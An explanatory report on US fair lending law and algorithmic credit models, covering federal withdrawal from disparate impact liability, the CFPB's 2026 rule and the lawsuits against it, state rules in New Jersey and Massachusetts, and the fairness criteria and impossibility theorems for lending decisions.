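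The monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart and hold that an alternative model must match the current model's measured accuracy. It warned that lenders would then rarely adopt less discriminatory models, and that testing could become "window-dressing". The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the dispute unresolved. Upstart, the advocacy groups and the monitor jointly asked regulators to clarify when a lender must adopt an alternative.

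## Which authorities still require the disparate impact test

A lender needs to consider alternative models only where someone can still enforce the disparate impact test against it. Federal agencies have mostly stopped applying the test since 2025. It still applies to home loans under federal law, because the Supreme Court has ruled that the housing statute allows it, and some states apply it to lenders under their own laws. Whether federal law applies the test to credit cards, car loans and other borrowing not secured by a home is disputed, and two lawsuits filed in 2026 may settle the question.

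### The federal withdrawal

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 commits the government to eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", a passage HUD later quoted. The order also directs agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of the laws and rules that impose such liability, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026).

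The main objection to the test in the order, that it creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination whenever groups have different outcomes, fits the lending cases poorly. Wells Fargo did not dispute the gap in its refinancing approvals, but the plaintiffs still failed to get a class action certified because they could not show what had caused the gap.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute or stop a private plaintiff from suing, but it can change what examiners look for. In July 2025 the OCC removed disparate impact from its fair lending handbook, and the FDIC made a similar change to its manual in August. The law firm briefing *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (Cooley, 2026) describes such edits as part of a wider effort to curb fair lending supervision. These edits could considerably change lenders' behaviour, since the people Black and colleagues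 interviewed named examinations as the main reason for testing models.

The CFPB went further in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. It deleted Regulation B's statement that Congress had intended an "effects test" to apply to decisions about creditworthiness, and added a statement that the Act does not provide for the test. It also deleted a comment warning that neutral factors in a scoring system could be challenged for their effects. The rule does not amend the equivalent regulation for certain car dealers, which the Federal Reserve still writes.

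The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its draft rule, most of them opposed. Many commenters warned that discrimination by automated models would be hard to prove without the disparate impact test. The CFPB replied that the test could burden developers of AI models that might expand access to credit. It also said that policy could not override the law, so its defence of the rule rests on its interpretation of the statute.

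### The argument over the statute

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and the other protected characteristics, but the ban does not mention the effects of a creditor's practices.

The CFPB begins with *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case. The Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact if its wording refers to the results of an action as well as the motive, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The housing statute makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and a landlord's policy can do that whatever the landlord's motive. The employment statute similarly forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. The credit statute has no similar phrase. The CFPB compares it to a plain ban on age discrimination in employment,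 which the justices in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) agreed did not cover disparate impact.

Opponents argue that "on the basis of" refers to effects, because the Supreme Court had used the phrase in *Griggs* shortly before Congress passed the Act. They also point out that the Act uses "because" when it protects people who receive public assistance or exercise their consumer rights. If Congress chose its words deliberately, "on the basis of" might be broader. The CFPB replies that the difference is probably grammatical and that *Griggs* used the two expressions interchangeably. This answers the argument about word choice well, but *Griggs* also allowed disparate impact claims under a statute that used "because of", so neither expression rules them out.

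Another argument is that the Act tells courts setting punitive damages to consider how far the creditor's failure to comply was "intentional", which suggests that some violations are not. According to the CFPB, the word may only distinguish degrees of intent, such as recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing. A simpler answer is that the clause applies to every requirement in the Act, including the duty to notify refused applicants, which a lender can easily breach by mistake. The clause would therefore be useful even if all discrimination under the Act had to be intentional.

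The Fair Housing Act's lending provision is a bigger problem for the CFPB. Like the credit statute, it bans discrimination without mentioning effects, yet *Inclusive Communities* held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB attributes this to two features of the surrounding text:

- A neighbouring section of the housing statute does refer to effects. The Court cited *Board of Education v. Harris* (1979), in which it had applied a disparate impact standard to a general ban on discrimination because the same sentence also contained a ban based on effects.
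- The lending section lets property appraisers consider factors other than protected characteristics. An appraiser who values a house lower because of the local schools is not acting because of race, so this exemption would be pointless unless effects alone could break the law.

The credit statute's exemptions, by contrast, mostly allow lenders to do things that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a scoring model. The CFPB's distinction is reasonable, but it relies heavily on a clause about appraisers that Congress added well after the original ban. It would also mean that two similarly worded bans impose different tests on the same mortgage.

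The legislative history favours the CFPB's opponents. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and named *Griggs* as a guide. Supporters of the rule object that the ban dates from 1974, but Congress reenacted the whole Act in 1976, when it added race to the ban. Opponents also cite the 1974 hearings. A draft had defined discrimination as making an "invidious distinction", and a witness warned that this might require proof of intent. The subcommittee removed the definition.

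The CFPB accepts that the reports support disparate impact claims, but does not consider the reports sufficient without supporting words in the statute. Whether a judge accepts the test therefore depends largely on whether the judge finds the word "discriminate" ambiguous. A judge who does will probably consult the legislative history, which supports the test, but one who finds the word clear may not consider that history at all.

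Regulators applied the test for decades, and Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. Two federal appeals courts have held that the Act allows disparate impact claims, the Ninth Circuit in 1982 and the Fifth Circuit in 1987, although the Supreme Court later vacated the Fifth Circuit's judgment on other grounds. The D.C. and Sixth Circuits assumed that the Act allows such claims without deciding the question. The CFPB notes that none of these courts analysed the text closely. Appeals courts gave much broader support to disparate impact claims under the housing statute.

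The CFPB also worries that the test pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, which could violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Critics replied that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders doing so, and that approving one applicant does not normally take a loan away from another. The CFPB did not decide the constitutional question, but it prefers a reading of the Act that avoids it. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court had a similar concern about quotas, but it limited the test rather than abolishing it.

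### The two suits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first suit, *NFHA v. CFPB*, in federal court in Washington on 27 May 2026, joined by the advocacy group Rise Economy and two firms that help lenders test for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI. The plaintiffs argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority and broke the rules on how agencies make regulations. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect while the case continued.

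Judge Beryl Howell will decide the case mainly on the CFPB's record of how it made the rule. Her deadlines for the parties' written arguments run from 29 September 2026 to 12 January 2027, so a decision is unlikely before 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the loser to appeal and says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. They object to the end of the effects test, the narrowing of the ban on discouraging applicants, and the limits on special purpose credit programs, according to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Appeals from the two suits would go to different courts. If those courts disagreed, the Supreme Court would be more likely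 to take up the question.

A victory for the plaintiffs might not settle the meaning of the Act. A judge could set the rule aside because the CFPB had explained it badly or allowed too little time for comments. This would restore the old wording of Regulation B, but a lender could still argue in another case that the Act covers only intentional discrimination.

Applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under the Act. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes without deferring to an agency. The CFPB acknowledges this. A court in the Ninth Circuit would also have to consider that circuit's 1982 decision.

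If a court finds the CFPB rule invalid, the Act still shields lenders from liability for anything they did in good faith in conformity with it. A lender that in July 2026 stopped checking its model for disparities would probably rely on this defence. A plaintiff might answer that the rule only removed a ground of liability, and that no lender had to adopt a particular model to conform with it. The question could matter for years, since applicants generally have five years to sue.

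### Home loans

The CFPB's rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act. *Inclusive Communities* binds every federal court, so a mortgage applicant can bring a disparate impact claim regardless of agency policy. The suits against Wells Fargo and Navy Federal are private cases of this kind.

On 14 January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its regulation on how to decide disparate impact claims. It allowed 30 days for comments instead of its usual 60, saying it had already received tens of thousands of comments on earlier versions. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the existing regulation remains in place.

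HUD argues that its regulation is unnecessary because case law keeps developing and courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute. It says deleting the regulation would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. Deletion would not affect the right to bring a claim, which comes from the Act, but it would remove the rule on who has to prove what. Each court would then follow its own precedents on the burden of proof, and a lender operating nationally could face different requirements in different regions.

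### New Jersey's rule

New Jersey has one of the most detailed disparate impact rules for lenders. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025, eighteen months after the division proposed them. The rules implement the state's Law Against Discrimination, which covers lending institutions and protects several characteristics missing from the federal credit statute, including disability, sexual orientation, gender identity and military service. *N.J. Attorney General Preserves Disparate Impact Theory of Lending Discrimination for Borrowers* (Jaworski and Bernstein, 2026) contrasts the rules with the federal withdrawal.

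Under the rules, a neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect is illegal unless it is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest" and no less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same interest. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights defines each part of this phrase:

- A *substantial* interest is a core interest directly related to what the organisation does. Avoiding bad debts would presumably qualify for a lender.
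- A *legitimate* interest is genuine, not an excuse invented afterwards.
- A *nondiscriminatory* interest does not itself discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic.

The effect can be actual or predictable. An applicant or the attorney general could therefore challenge a scoring model before launch if the lender had approved it and evidence showed it would cause a disparity, but not while the lender was still debating it internally. Complaints can go to the division or to the state's Superior Court.

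Both sides need empirical evidence. An applicant cannot win with only anecdotes about women who were refused and men who were approved, but can add them to statistics. In the two-group example, approval rates of 56% and 72% would be the right kind of evidence.

The most demanding provision concerns "housing and housing financial assistance", which seems to include mortgages. Once the applicant has shown a disparity, the lender must prove that its practice is necessary and that no less-discriminatory alternative exists. It can do this by identifying the options it considered and explaining its choice. In employment, public accommodations and contracting, the complainant must prove that an alternative exists. The rules on the burden of proof do not mention credit cards or car loans, so a card issuer might argue that its loans count as contracting and fall under this easier standard.

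For mortgage lenders, the result is close to the duty to search that Black, Koepke and colleagues proposed. Suppose the lender in the example compared 300 models before choosing one that gave group B an adverse impact ratio of 0.78. In New Jersey, its defence would rely mainly on its records of the other 299 and its reasons for rejecting them. A lender that had built only one model would have little evidence to offer there, but under HUD's rule it could still win if the applicant failed to identify an alternative.

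The rules require an alternative to "achieve the same interest" but don't specify how well it must perform, so it is unclear whether a lender can reject a model that would cut its profit by 5%, like the one in the earlier example. The state maintains that the rules "do not create additional liability", as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025) reports. The state may be right about which practices are illegal, but requiring the lender to disprove alternatives will still decide some close cases. Mortgage bankers have challenged the rules in court.

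### The Earnest settlement and unfair-practices law

Massachusetts applied its consumer protection statute, which bans "unfair and deceptive acts and practices" in business, to a lender. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 10 July 2025) reported an agreement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances private student loans. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

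The state's case in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* first concerns Earnest's scorecard for refinancing. Earnest's staff chose the inputs and their weights based on what they thought would predict default. Until September 2017, one input was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. The attorney general alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised, both in approvals and in loan terms. The agreement does not give the size of the disparity.

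Some of the allegations concerned decisions outside the scorecard. Until June 2023 Earnest automatically rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card, before assessing whether they could repay. Until 2018 its underwriters could also override the model with little written guidance, for instance to offer a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm.

According to the attorney general, Earnest then designed another model, for new student loans, partly or wholly to replicate its refinancing decisions. Such a model is trained on the company's past decisions rather than on repayment, so it would inherit any bias in them. Reproducing those decisions accurately would not justify a disparity, because it would not show that the model predicted repayment.

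Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to several continuing duties:

- It must test its models and automatic rejection rules for fair lending problems every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee.
- It must keep an inventory of each model's algorithm, training data, settings, dates of use and test results.
- It must record each applicant's inputs, prediction and outcome, including later defaults on approved loans.
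- It may not use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank as an input, or reject people automatically for lacking a green card.
- It must report to the attorney general on its compliance, initially and then annually for three years.

The agreement does not specify an adverse impact ratio or a test of statistical significance, so Earnest has to choose its own measures. It also bans two inputs outright, without comparing their predictive value with the harm they cause. The settlement therefore shows what one state will demand of a lender, but gives little indication of how a court would apply the three-step test to a college's default rate.

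In *No AI Law?*, Metrey (2025) stresses that Massachusetts acted against Earnest without a statute on AI. The attorney general argued that Earnest had violated the federal credit statute, and that this was also an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law. Much of this argument fails if the CFPB is right that the federal statute does not cover disparate impact. The attorney general also treated the failure to test models and guard against disparities as unfair in itself under the state law, a claim that does not depend on the federal statute.

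Unfair-practices law can also apply without a comparison between groups. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A creditworthy applicant of any race could argue that being refused by a badly built model is such an injury. In 2022 the CFPB changed its examination manual to treat discrimination as an unfair practice, but a federal court in Texas set the change aside in 2023. State laws have their own wording and case law, so that decision does not settle what state attorneys general can do under them.

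### Other states and federal attempts to displace their laws

On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued joint guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that their offices will continue to enforce them. NFHA (2026) welcomed the guidance, which covers lending, housing, employment, education and healthcare. Guidance cannot create liability that a state's statutes do not already impose, but this guidance is a warning to lenders not to assume that the states have followed the federal withdrawal.

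Some state disparate impact laws cover employment rather than lending, including an Illinois provision on discriminatory effects of AI, in force since January 2026, and a New York law of December 2025. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first passed, did cover lending and required businesses to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions about consumers. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026 and continued to debate its contents, so the 2024 text may not reflect lenders' current duties.

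The federal government has also tried to limit such state laws. In Executive Order 14281, the president told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact rules. In a December 2025 order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and criticised Colorado's. Neither order can cancel a state law; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

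New Jersey's rule seems fairly likely to survive a claim that federal credit law overrides it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act preserves state laws on credit discrimination unless they are inconsistent with it, and the CFPB cannot find a state law inconsistent if it gives applicants more protection. That provision would not block a constitutional challenge arguing that the rule pushes lenders to consider race. The rule also implements a general anti-discrimination statute, so a campaign against AI laws would not obviously apply to it.

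National banks are only partly shielded from state oversight. After New York's attorney general began investigating racial disparities in their mortgage lending, the Supreme Court held in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) that a state could not inspect their records as a bank supervisor would, but could sue them to enforce its own fair lending law.

### Which loans face which test

| Loan | Federal agencies | Private suits under federal law | Examples of state law |
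|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage or other loan secured by a home | Told to give disparate impact low priority; HUD's rule still in place | Disparate impact claims allowed under the Fair Housing Act | New Jersey: test applies, and the lender must disprove alternatives |
| Credit card, car, personal or student loan | CFPB recognises only disparate treatment | Disparate impact disputed | New Jersey: test applies, but who must prove an alternative is less clear; Massachusetts: unfair-practices claim possible |
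| Business loan not secured by a home | CFPB recognises only disparate treatment | Disparate impact disputed | New Jersey: test applies to lending institutions |

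## Why the statistical fairness criteria cannot all be met together

The law sets no target figure for a lender that must justify group disparities, for instance in its mortgage approvals. Computer scientists have tried to supply one, and *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) notes that they have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness. Some of these resemble parts of the legal tests, but a lender cannot comply by meeting all of them, because several of the definitions contradict each other whenever groups repay at different rates.

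### Four criteria and their legal counterparts

In the formulas below, *G* is an applicant's group. *D* is 1 if the lender approves the loan and 0 if it refuses. *Y* is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if they would default.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = B).

Demographic parity resembles the first step of a disparate impact case, in which the plaintiff compares approval rates. The lender in the two-group example fails it, with approval rates of 72% and 56%. A court would then consider the lender's justification, but demographic parity does not allow for one. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) adds that a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other. A variant, conditional demographic parity, compares only similar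 applicants. In an example from *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), men and women with identical credit scores have the same chance of approval. This variant is closer to the regressions that experts present in court, but it does not examine the credit score itself.

Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would default:

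P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), for *y* = 1 and *y* = 0.

Equal opportunity is the half of equalized odds that concerns applicants who would repay. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, compared the main criteria with American lending law and found that equal opportunity fits well with decisions in which courts compared only qualified applicants. However, courts judge who is qualified from incomes, debts and credit records, while the criterion depends on who would repay. The other half, which concerns applicants who would default, has little legal counterpart. An applicant might sue over a wrongful refusal, but is unlikely to complain that the lender approved too few of their group's future defaulters.

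Calibration applies to a score *S*, and requires each value to mean the same thing in both groups:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = B), for every score *s*.

If the score is a predicted probability of repayment, a stricter version requires both sides to equal *s*. Calibration resembles the business justification, because a lender can use it as evidence that its score predicts repayment in every group. But a lender can discriminate blatantly and still have calibrated scores. Suppose a lender ignored applicants' records and gave everyone in group A a score of 0.9 and everyone in group B 0.7. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the lender would have committed disparate treatment.

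Individual fairness requires similar decisions for similar applicants:

|*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*′)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of approval for someone with record *x*, and *d* measures how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for the loan. This resembles the comparison of similar applicants in a disparate treatment case. But disparate treatment depends on the lender's reason. A lender that refused every application received on a Tuesday would violate individual fairness, but not anti-discrimination law. Someone also has to choose *d*. If it treats a career break as an important difference, a model can refuse many women returning from maternity leave and still satisfy the criterion.

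Kumar and colleagues stress that none of these criteria can establish whether a decision was legal, although they might be useful as evidence.

### Where the conflict comes from

The conflict follows from arithmetic. In a group of *N* applicants, a fraction *r* would repay. The lender approves a fraction *t* of those who would repay, and a fraction *v* of all the applicants it approves would repay (its precision).

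1. The lender approves *N* × *r* × *t* people who repay.
2. They make up a share *v* of its borrowers, so it also approves *N* × *r* × *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* people who default.
3. The group contains *N* × (1 − *r*) people who would default.

Dividing the second quantity by the third gives the approval rate among defaulters, *f*:

*f* = *t* × *r*/(1 − *r*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

In the example, *t* is 76% and *v* is 95% in both groups, so the results are:

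- Group A: 0.76 × 0.9/0.1 × 0.05/0.95 = 36%
- Group B: 0.76 × 0.7/0.3 × 0.05/0.95 = 9.3%

The lender approves the same share of repayers in each group and its approvals are equally precise, but a defaulter from group A is almost four times as likely to get a loan as one from group B. Defaulters make up 5% of the borrowers in each group, but they come from only 100 defaulters among group A's applicants and 300 among group B's. Different software would not remove this disparity while keeping the other two measures equal, because the formula holds for any set of decisions.

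A group's approval rate is *r* × *t*/*v*, so if *t* and *v* are the same in both groups, the adverse impact ratio (the ratio of their approval rates) equals the ratio of their base rates, 0.7/0.9 or 0.78. Even a perfect predictor, which would approve all 900 repayers in group A, all 700 in group B and no defaulters, would have a ratio just short of four-fifths.

The lender can raise the ratio only by letting *t* or *v* differ between the groups. The alternative model that raised it to 0.82 by swapping 16 approvals approved 78% of group B's repayers and 74% of group A's.

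The table compares the lender's decisions with four alternatives. In each cell, the first figure is for group A and the second for group B. The profit figures use the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of two models.

| Decisions | All applicants approved | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Precision | Profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current model | 72%, 56% | 76%, 76% | 36%, 9% | 95%, 95% | $576,000 |
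| Perfect prediction | 90%, 70% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | $1,600,000 |
| Equalised odds | 72%, 64% | 76%, 76% | 36%, 36% | 95%, 83% | −$224,000 |
| Equal approval and precision | 56%, 56% | 59%, 76% | 28%, 9% | 95%, 95% | $504,000 |
| Compromise | 70%, 62% | 74%, 80% | 30%, 20% | 96%, 90% | $326,000 |

In the third row, the lender achieves equalised odds by approving 80 more defaulters in group B, and loses money. A real lender would probably approve fewer people in both groups instead. In the fourth row, it achieves demographic parity by refusing 160 more people in group A, and a creditworthy member of that group is then much less likely to be approved than one in group B.

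### The theorems

Researchers proved the main results during a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

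Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that if base rates differ and precision is equal, two groups cannot have equal error rates of both kinds. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the second finding made some disparity of the first kind unavoidable. Her proof uses the formula above, with reoffending in place of repayment. The exception is a perfect predictor, since *f* is zero in both groups when *v* is 1.

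Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Applied to lending, their three conditions are:

- The score is calibrated in each group, in the stricter sense.
- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

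All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the lender can predict perfectly. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof, which is easy to follow with the example's numbers. Let *m*₁ be the average score of repayers and *m*₀ that of defaulters. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

0.9 = 0.9*m*₁ + 0.1*m*₀ and

0.7 = 0.7*m*₁ + 0.3*m*₀.

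Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.2 = 0.2(*m*₁ − *m*₀), so *m*₁ − *m*₀ must be 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every repayer must score 1 and every defaulter 0. The result does not depend on how the lender produces the scores, so replacing the model with loan officers would not avoid it.

Smola and Smola also show that when base rates differ, any two of demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration conflict unless the scores are useless or perfect. For example, if *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the gap in approval rates is 0.2(*t* − *f*). The gap disappears only if the lender approves defaulters as often as repayers, which would make its decisions unrelated to repayment.

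The fourth row of the table is not a counterexample, although it combines equal approval rates with equal precision. Equal precision is weaker than calibration because it concerns only approved applicants. In that row, 84% of the people refused in group A would have repaid, compared with 38% in group B, so calibration fails among refused applicants.

One theorem states that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair. As long as the groups' data differ in some way, a model that satisfies every criterion on the list will violate another one that isn't on it. The theorem holds even when the groups have the same base rates.

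*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026), a mortgage study, gives an example of such a further criterion: how much refused applicants would have to change, for instance in income or debt, to win approval. Women needed larger changes than men even when the model met standard parity criteria. Penalizing this gap during training more than halved it and changed the model's predictions modestly. Whether a court would care about the gap is a separate question. Smola and Smola's theorem covers every possible statistical difference between groups, and most of these have no legal significance.

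### How far the theorems constrain lenders

A lender may be able to satisfy the criteria approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that small violations of all three conditions are possible only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Smola and Smola give a more usable limit. For a yes-or-no decision, it is

|*t* − *f*| ≤ (*ε* + *ρ*) / |*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ|,

where *ε* is the gap in approval rates and *ρ* is the larger of the gaps among repayers and among defaulters. The left side measures how well the lender separates repayers from defaulters within a group.

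In the example, *t* − *f* is 67 points in group B and the base rates differ by 20 points, so the two gaps must add up to at least 13 points. They actually add up to 43, so less than a third of the total is unavoidable under the theorem. The compromise in the last row of the table reduces the total to about 18 points and raises the adverse impact ratio to 0.89, but it also cuts profit by 43%.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) derives a limit for a different set of measures: overall accuracy and the two error rates. If each measure may differ between groups by at most *γ*, a model's two error rates can differ from each other by at most 2*γ* divided by the gap in base rates. When base rates are 20 points apart, a tolerance of 5 points gives a limit of 50 points, which leaves many models to choose from. Reducing the tolerance to 1 point lowers the limit to 10 points.

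Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) question the base rates. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, they describe an imaginary world in which protected characteristics have no causal effect on repayment, either directly or through applicants' finances. Base rates are equal in that world, so the criteria no longer conflict. They adjusted applicants' records to approximate this world and trained models on the adjusted records. In simulations and on American mortgage data, the models satisfied several criteria together without losing predictive performance.

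How much adjusting the data helps a lender depends on why the base rates differ. If the records exaggerate group B's defaults, perhaps because collectors report its missed payments more often, correcting the records would also improve the lender's predictions. But if past discrimination left members of group B with smaller savings, 300 of them would still default on actual loans, and a lender can lose money using a model that performs well on the adjusted data. Approving more of these applicants might be good policy, but someone would have to pay for the defaults.

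The law also rarely requires exact equality. The four-fifths rule allows a gap, and a lender can justify a larger one. Neither American lending statute requires equal approval rates among applicants who would default. A lender with an approval-rate ratio of 0.78 and a well-calibrated model may therefore comply, so the theorems do not show that its legal duties conflict.

The theorems mean that a critic can nearly always find a measure on which a model looks biased. Kleinberg and colleagues write that almost any set of scores is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias". Such criticisms have so far had little success in court. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2022 that nobody had successfully challenged credit scores under the disparate impact test.

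Some apparent violations are due to chance. Hurlin and colleagues proposed statistical tests that account for this, and used them to look for gender differences in a set of consumer loans. When the model used gender as an input, the tests detected unfairness. Without it, most models passed, but some highly flexible ones still failed. The training settings also strongly affected the results. In some cases, giving every applicant the same value for a single input let the model pass with little loss of accuracy.

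### What each criterion costs

The best-known estimate of these costs comes from Hardt and colleagues' 2016 paper. They used 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003 and counted a person as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They divided people into Asian, Black, Hispanic and white groups and simulated a lender that made money if less than 18% of its borrowers defaulted. Approving someone who defaulted therefore cost the lender about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as refusing someone who would have repaid.

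The lender earned the most by setting a separate, profit-maximising cutoff for each race. The table shows how much of that profit it kept under each of the other rules.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---:|
| The same cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single score cutoff for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Under demographic parity, they were more likely to qualify. Equalised odds was expensive for the lender because the score predicted default less well for some groups than others. The lender had to treat every group as if it were as hard to predict as the hardest one, and make some decisions at random.

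These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The scores are more than twenty years old, and default on any account is far more common than default on a new loan, which was about 2% at the same cutoff. To satisfy the last three criteria, the simulated lender set different cutoffs by race, which an American lender could not lawfully do. The ranking is still informative, because equal opportunity, which has the closest legal counterpart of the three, cost less than a quarter as much as demographic parity.

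Later work on credit scoring has mostly favoured equalised odds. Hurlin and colleagues report that *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) compared criteria by their effect on profit and recommended equalised odds because it accounts for the different costs of the two kinds of mistake. *The more the merrier* (2025) repeats this recommendation and warns that demographic parity could harm the people it is meant to help by giving them loans they cannot repay. This is a reasonable argument for measuring error rates but a less convincing one for making both equal, since Hardt and colleagues found that equalising the second rate more than doubled the cost.

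Some models score well on several criteria because they predict poorly. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) tested models on several credit datasets. On one of them, with sex as the protected characteristic, a simple Bayesian model had an approval gap of 0.2 points and a precision gap of 5.2. A neural network had gaps of 6.6 and 2.2 points, so which of the two looked fairer would depend on the criterion. A third model, which classified applicants by their nearest neighbours in the data, had gaps of 0.6 and 0.1 points. These small gaps are unsurprising because its decisions hardly depended on creditworthiness. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on repayers and defaulters, was 50.6%, and guessing would achieve 50%.

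### Several protected characteristics at once

A lender that checks each protected characteristic separately can miss disparities between groups defined by combinations of them.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 80% | 48% | 64% |
| Group B | 48% | 80% | 64% |
| Both | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The adverse impact ratio is 1.00 both by group and by sex. But women in group A and men in group B are only 60% as likely to get a loan as men in group A and women in group B. Computer scientists call this pattern fairness gerrymandering.

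The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites research showing that standard methods can satisfy fairness criteria for each protected characteristic separately while leaving severe disparities between combinations of characteristics. These disparities grow with the number of characteristics. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) illustrates this with predictions of reoffending. Correcting for a two-way split by ethnicity left gaps between subgroups. Only a penalty covering all the protected characteristics produced similar predictions for every combination, and it reduced accuracy by an amount that depended on the penalty's weight.

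A lender could treat each combination of characteristics as a separate group, but *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) points out that the number of combinations grows exponentially while the sample in each one shrinks. Two sexes, five racial groups, three age bands and two marital statuses make 60 combinations. If 2,000 applicants were spread evenly among them, each would contain about 33 people. With an approval rate of 64%, chance alone would typically move a subgroup's rate by about eight percentage points, so some subgroups would look badly treated even if the lender were even-handed.

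A model can appear to solve this problem by making the same prediction for everyone. *APFEx* (2025) reports zero disparity across combined groups, with 76% accuracy, on a standard dataset for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000. About 76% of the people in that dataset earn less than this, so predicting a low income for everyone would be just as accurate. The reported model may be doing little more than that. In lending, the equivalent would be to approve every applicant or none.

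Helping one group can also hurt another. When Coots and colleagues calibrated a lending platform's risk model for every group, approvals rose for women and fell for Black applicants. No theorem determines how to weigh these changes against each other. The Upstart monitor's rule against significant new disparities is workable, but it favours the current model, because a new disparity affecting a small group can block a change that would help a large one.

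A lender that sorts applicants into several price tiers could approve every group at the same rate but put most of one group in the most expensive tier. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* extends the criteria to this case by comparing the groups' shares of every tier.

### Tracing a gap to its causes

All these criteria except individual fairness use only the decisions or scores, the outcomes and the group labels. Hardt and colleagues showed that such data are not always enough to determine how a disparity arose. They described two scenarios. In one, a model uses an input that merely identifies the applicant's group, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses the applicant's wealth, which determines repayment and also differs between groups. The scores, outcomes and groups have exactly the same statistical pattern in both scenarios, so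 no test that uses only this information can distinguish them. Yet a court would probably see the first input as a proxy for the group and the second as a legitimate criterion.

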